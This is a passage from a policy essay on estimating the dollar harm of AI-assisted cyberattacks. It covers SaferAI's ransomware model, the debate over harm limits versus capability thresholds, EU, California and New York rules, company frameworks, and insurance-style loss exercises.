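How far an AI exceeds the limit also depends on whose estimates are used. At the baseline success rate and cost, each attempt causes about $52,000 of damage on average, so about 1,900 extra attempts a year would reach the $100 million limit. For an AI that solves the hardest task, SaferAI's simulated experts imply about 2,400 extra attempts, and the nine human experts' medians imply 10,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the study with Claude Opus 4.1, its medians implied 155,500. These figures range from 1.3 to 81 times the number of attempts that would reach the limit.

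These differences change how strong the safeguards must be. In the saturated setting, the most likely values imply that at most 21% of attacks may involve unrestricted use of the AI ($100 million divided by $486 million). The simulated peak implies that the developer needs no safeguards, and the 95th percentile implies a maximum of about 4%. If criminals who can't get the best AI use one from 2025 instead, they add $154 million in harm, so the total exceeds the $100 million limit whatever the developer of the best AI does.

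### Decisions that survive the spread

The estimates are still useful despite their hundredfold range, because many decisions depend on ratios. Suppose a safeguard stops AI from raising the ransomware gangs' probability of success. In the saturated setting, it removes about 66% of the damage AI adds, whether there are ten gangs or 40. A developer can therefore compare it with other safeguards without knowing the number of gangs. The comparison is less reliable if the experts disagree about which part of the attack AI makes easier.

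The estimates can also guide the choice of tests and research, because they show which uncertain inputs could move the result across the limit.

Ranking threats is somewhat riskier. An error that affects every scenario equally leaves the order unchanged, but a wrong count of ransomware gangs affects only the ransomware estimates and could change where they rank. Murray and colleagues still consider their results useful for setting priorities. That seems right where the differences between scenarios are large, excluding the two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce risk.

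A pass or fail line inside the range can't settle whether to release a model, because supporters of release can cite the peak and opponents can cite the 95th percentile. A line far outside the range is safer, but the range covers only what SaferAI's simulated experts considered plausible. Combining Opus 4.1's number of attempts with SaferAI's most likely values for the other parameters in the saturated setting gives about $21 billion a year, seven times the top of the published range.

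### Should harm estimates decide?

SaferAI's researchers want regulators to move towards limits on harm. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, they argue that companies can interpret qualitative thresholds differently and easily revise them when they become inconvenient. They cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. They also argue that numbers make a safety claim easier to audit, because the people making it have to write down their assumptions.

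Koessler and colleagues add that a common unit lets a company compare its spending on cyber risks with its spending on other dangers. They also say that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

The company then has a reason to produce a low estimate, and a model with many inputs makes this easy. Lowering each of the ransomware model's 12 main inputs by 10% would cut the saturated total from $590 million to about $167 million. The added damage would fall to $63 million, below the $100 million limit, although none of the 12 changes would look suspicious by itself. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and giving different parts of the estimate to different people. Regulators could also check the estimates, but they would need considerable expertise.

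They mainly recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. A developer would use the estimates to help set capability thresholds, then test its models against those thresholds as usual. Estimated harm above a set limit could also trigger a notice to the board or the regulator, or further tests. If the developer had good reasons to distrust the estimates, it could keep a capability threshold that they suggest is too lax.

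Sceptics worry about false precision. The Frontier Model Forum says that risk thresholds are difficult to implement reliably because future risks are so uncertain, and that capability thresholds are easier to measure. Fabien, the LessWrong commenter, objected that multiplying narrow estimates "just hides the massive uncertainty" in a model the organisers chose. Halstead and Righetti partly share this concern and describe their own figures as order-of-magnitude guides, but they think explicit estimates are better than intuition alone.

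The $100 million example supports the sceptics' case against strict limits. But capability thresholds don't remove the uncertainty about harm. The Forum acknowledges that developers still have to judge what counts as "significant" help to an attacker, and two developers can disagree about that without anyone noticing. For now, Koessler and colleagues' compromise seems the most sensible option. A harm estimate is good enough to trigger a closer look, and a published range gives outsiders something specific to challenge.

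### What laws and company frameworks ask for

The European Union comes closest to requiring risk models. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it model serious risks, including cyberattacks, estimate the probability and severity of harm in words or numbers, and set criteria for acceptable risk. They normally define their risk tiers by capability and may add risk estimates, so a company can follow the code without stating a tolerance in dollars.

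The code often refers to "state-of-the-art" methods, so its requirements depend on how good those methods are. Jan and Charbel (2025), in *A Call for Better Risk Modelling*, argue that current methods have severe flaws. They considered the problem urgent because enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced AI to publish and follow safety frameworks. Both laws use $1 billion in damage to define the disasters they cover. A risk tolerance also needs an acceptable probability of such a disaster, which neither law sets.

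SB 53's damage threshold applies to a single incident. The ransomware model's saturated setting has over 600 successful attacks a year, but each costs just under $1 million, so none would come close to the threshold. A worm like NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion, could exceed it. However, SB 53's definition covers cyberattacks that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, which could exclude a worm that a person wrote with AI's help.

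Company frameworks still mostly use capability thresholds. Some refer to harm without giving an amount:

- Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a framework with this wording 4% for setting a risk tolerance. It recommends stating the maximum acceptable risk, ideally as a probability and a severity.
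- One of Meta's thresholds is "widespread economic damage" through fraud and scams, according to the Frontier Model Forum. It doesn't say how much damage is widespread.
- xAI has numerical limits, but they apply to test results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists a limit of one answer per 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. Jackson and colleagues found that xAI had no such limit for cyber risks and relied on a basic refusal policy.

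#### Has anyone used a harm model to decide?

No developer or regulator appears to have published a decision based on comparing the output of a model like SaferAI's or GovAI's with a stated limit on harm. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of the system's capabilities, not an estimate of damage. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer because they assess overall risk, but the company's commitment to publish them does not include a dollar limit. Companies may use harm models privately. Righetti, who co-wrote the GovAI report, now leads threat modelling at OpenAI.

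Financial regulators have acted on the risk without a dollar estimate. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June. It then issued a public warning about advanced AI, according to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026), a notice from Malta's financial regulator. The supporting report, ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), includes hypothetical attack scenarios. A rating like "severe" was enough for a warning, but regulators can't use it to determine whether a particular safeguard reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

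### Pricing AI disasters like terrorist attacks

Insurers could help supply better damage estimates. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government copy a yearly exercise from its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. For that exercise, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but very small insurers to estimate what it would cost them. A third party combines and anonymises the answers. More than 700 insurers took part in 2017, according to one estimate, and the response rate has been at least 90%.

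In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The scenario specifies the coordinates of the crash and how long the cloud service takes to recover. Insurers work out their total losses and how much they, other insurers and the government would each pay. Total losses exceeded $240 billion in one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants.

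An AI version of the terrorism programme could include estimating the cost of a worm that wipes computers worldwide. Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers have the staff, data and habits for this kind of estimate, and that a detailed scenario helps governments find countermeasures even if the cost estimates are poor. The terrorism programme costs only $4–7 million a year to run, but Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI version might have to be much larger because an AI disaster could be global and set off further disasters.

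The exercise would improve only a risk model's estimate of damage per attack, because insurers wouldn't estimate how likely an attack is. That would still be valuable for worms, where GovAI's estimates of damage per attack run from $1 billion to $150 billion. If insurers narrowed the range to $20–60 billion, a regulator with a limit of $1 billion a year in expected damage could set the maximum acceptable yearly chance of an attack between 1.7% and 5%. The regulator would still need someone else to estimate the actual chance. Insurers might also miss uninsured losses.

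Insurers also need estimates of likelihood to set premiums. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the US think tank CSIS, notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and that AI is spreading much faster. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's safety reporting system, to record the frequency and size of losses. These records would also help regulators test the frequency estimates behind a harm limit.
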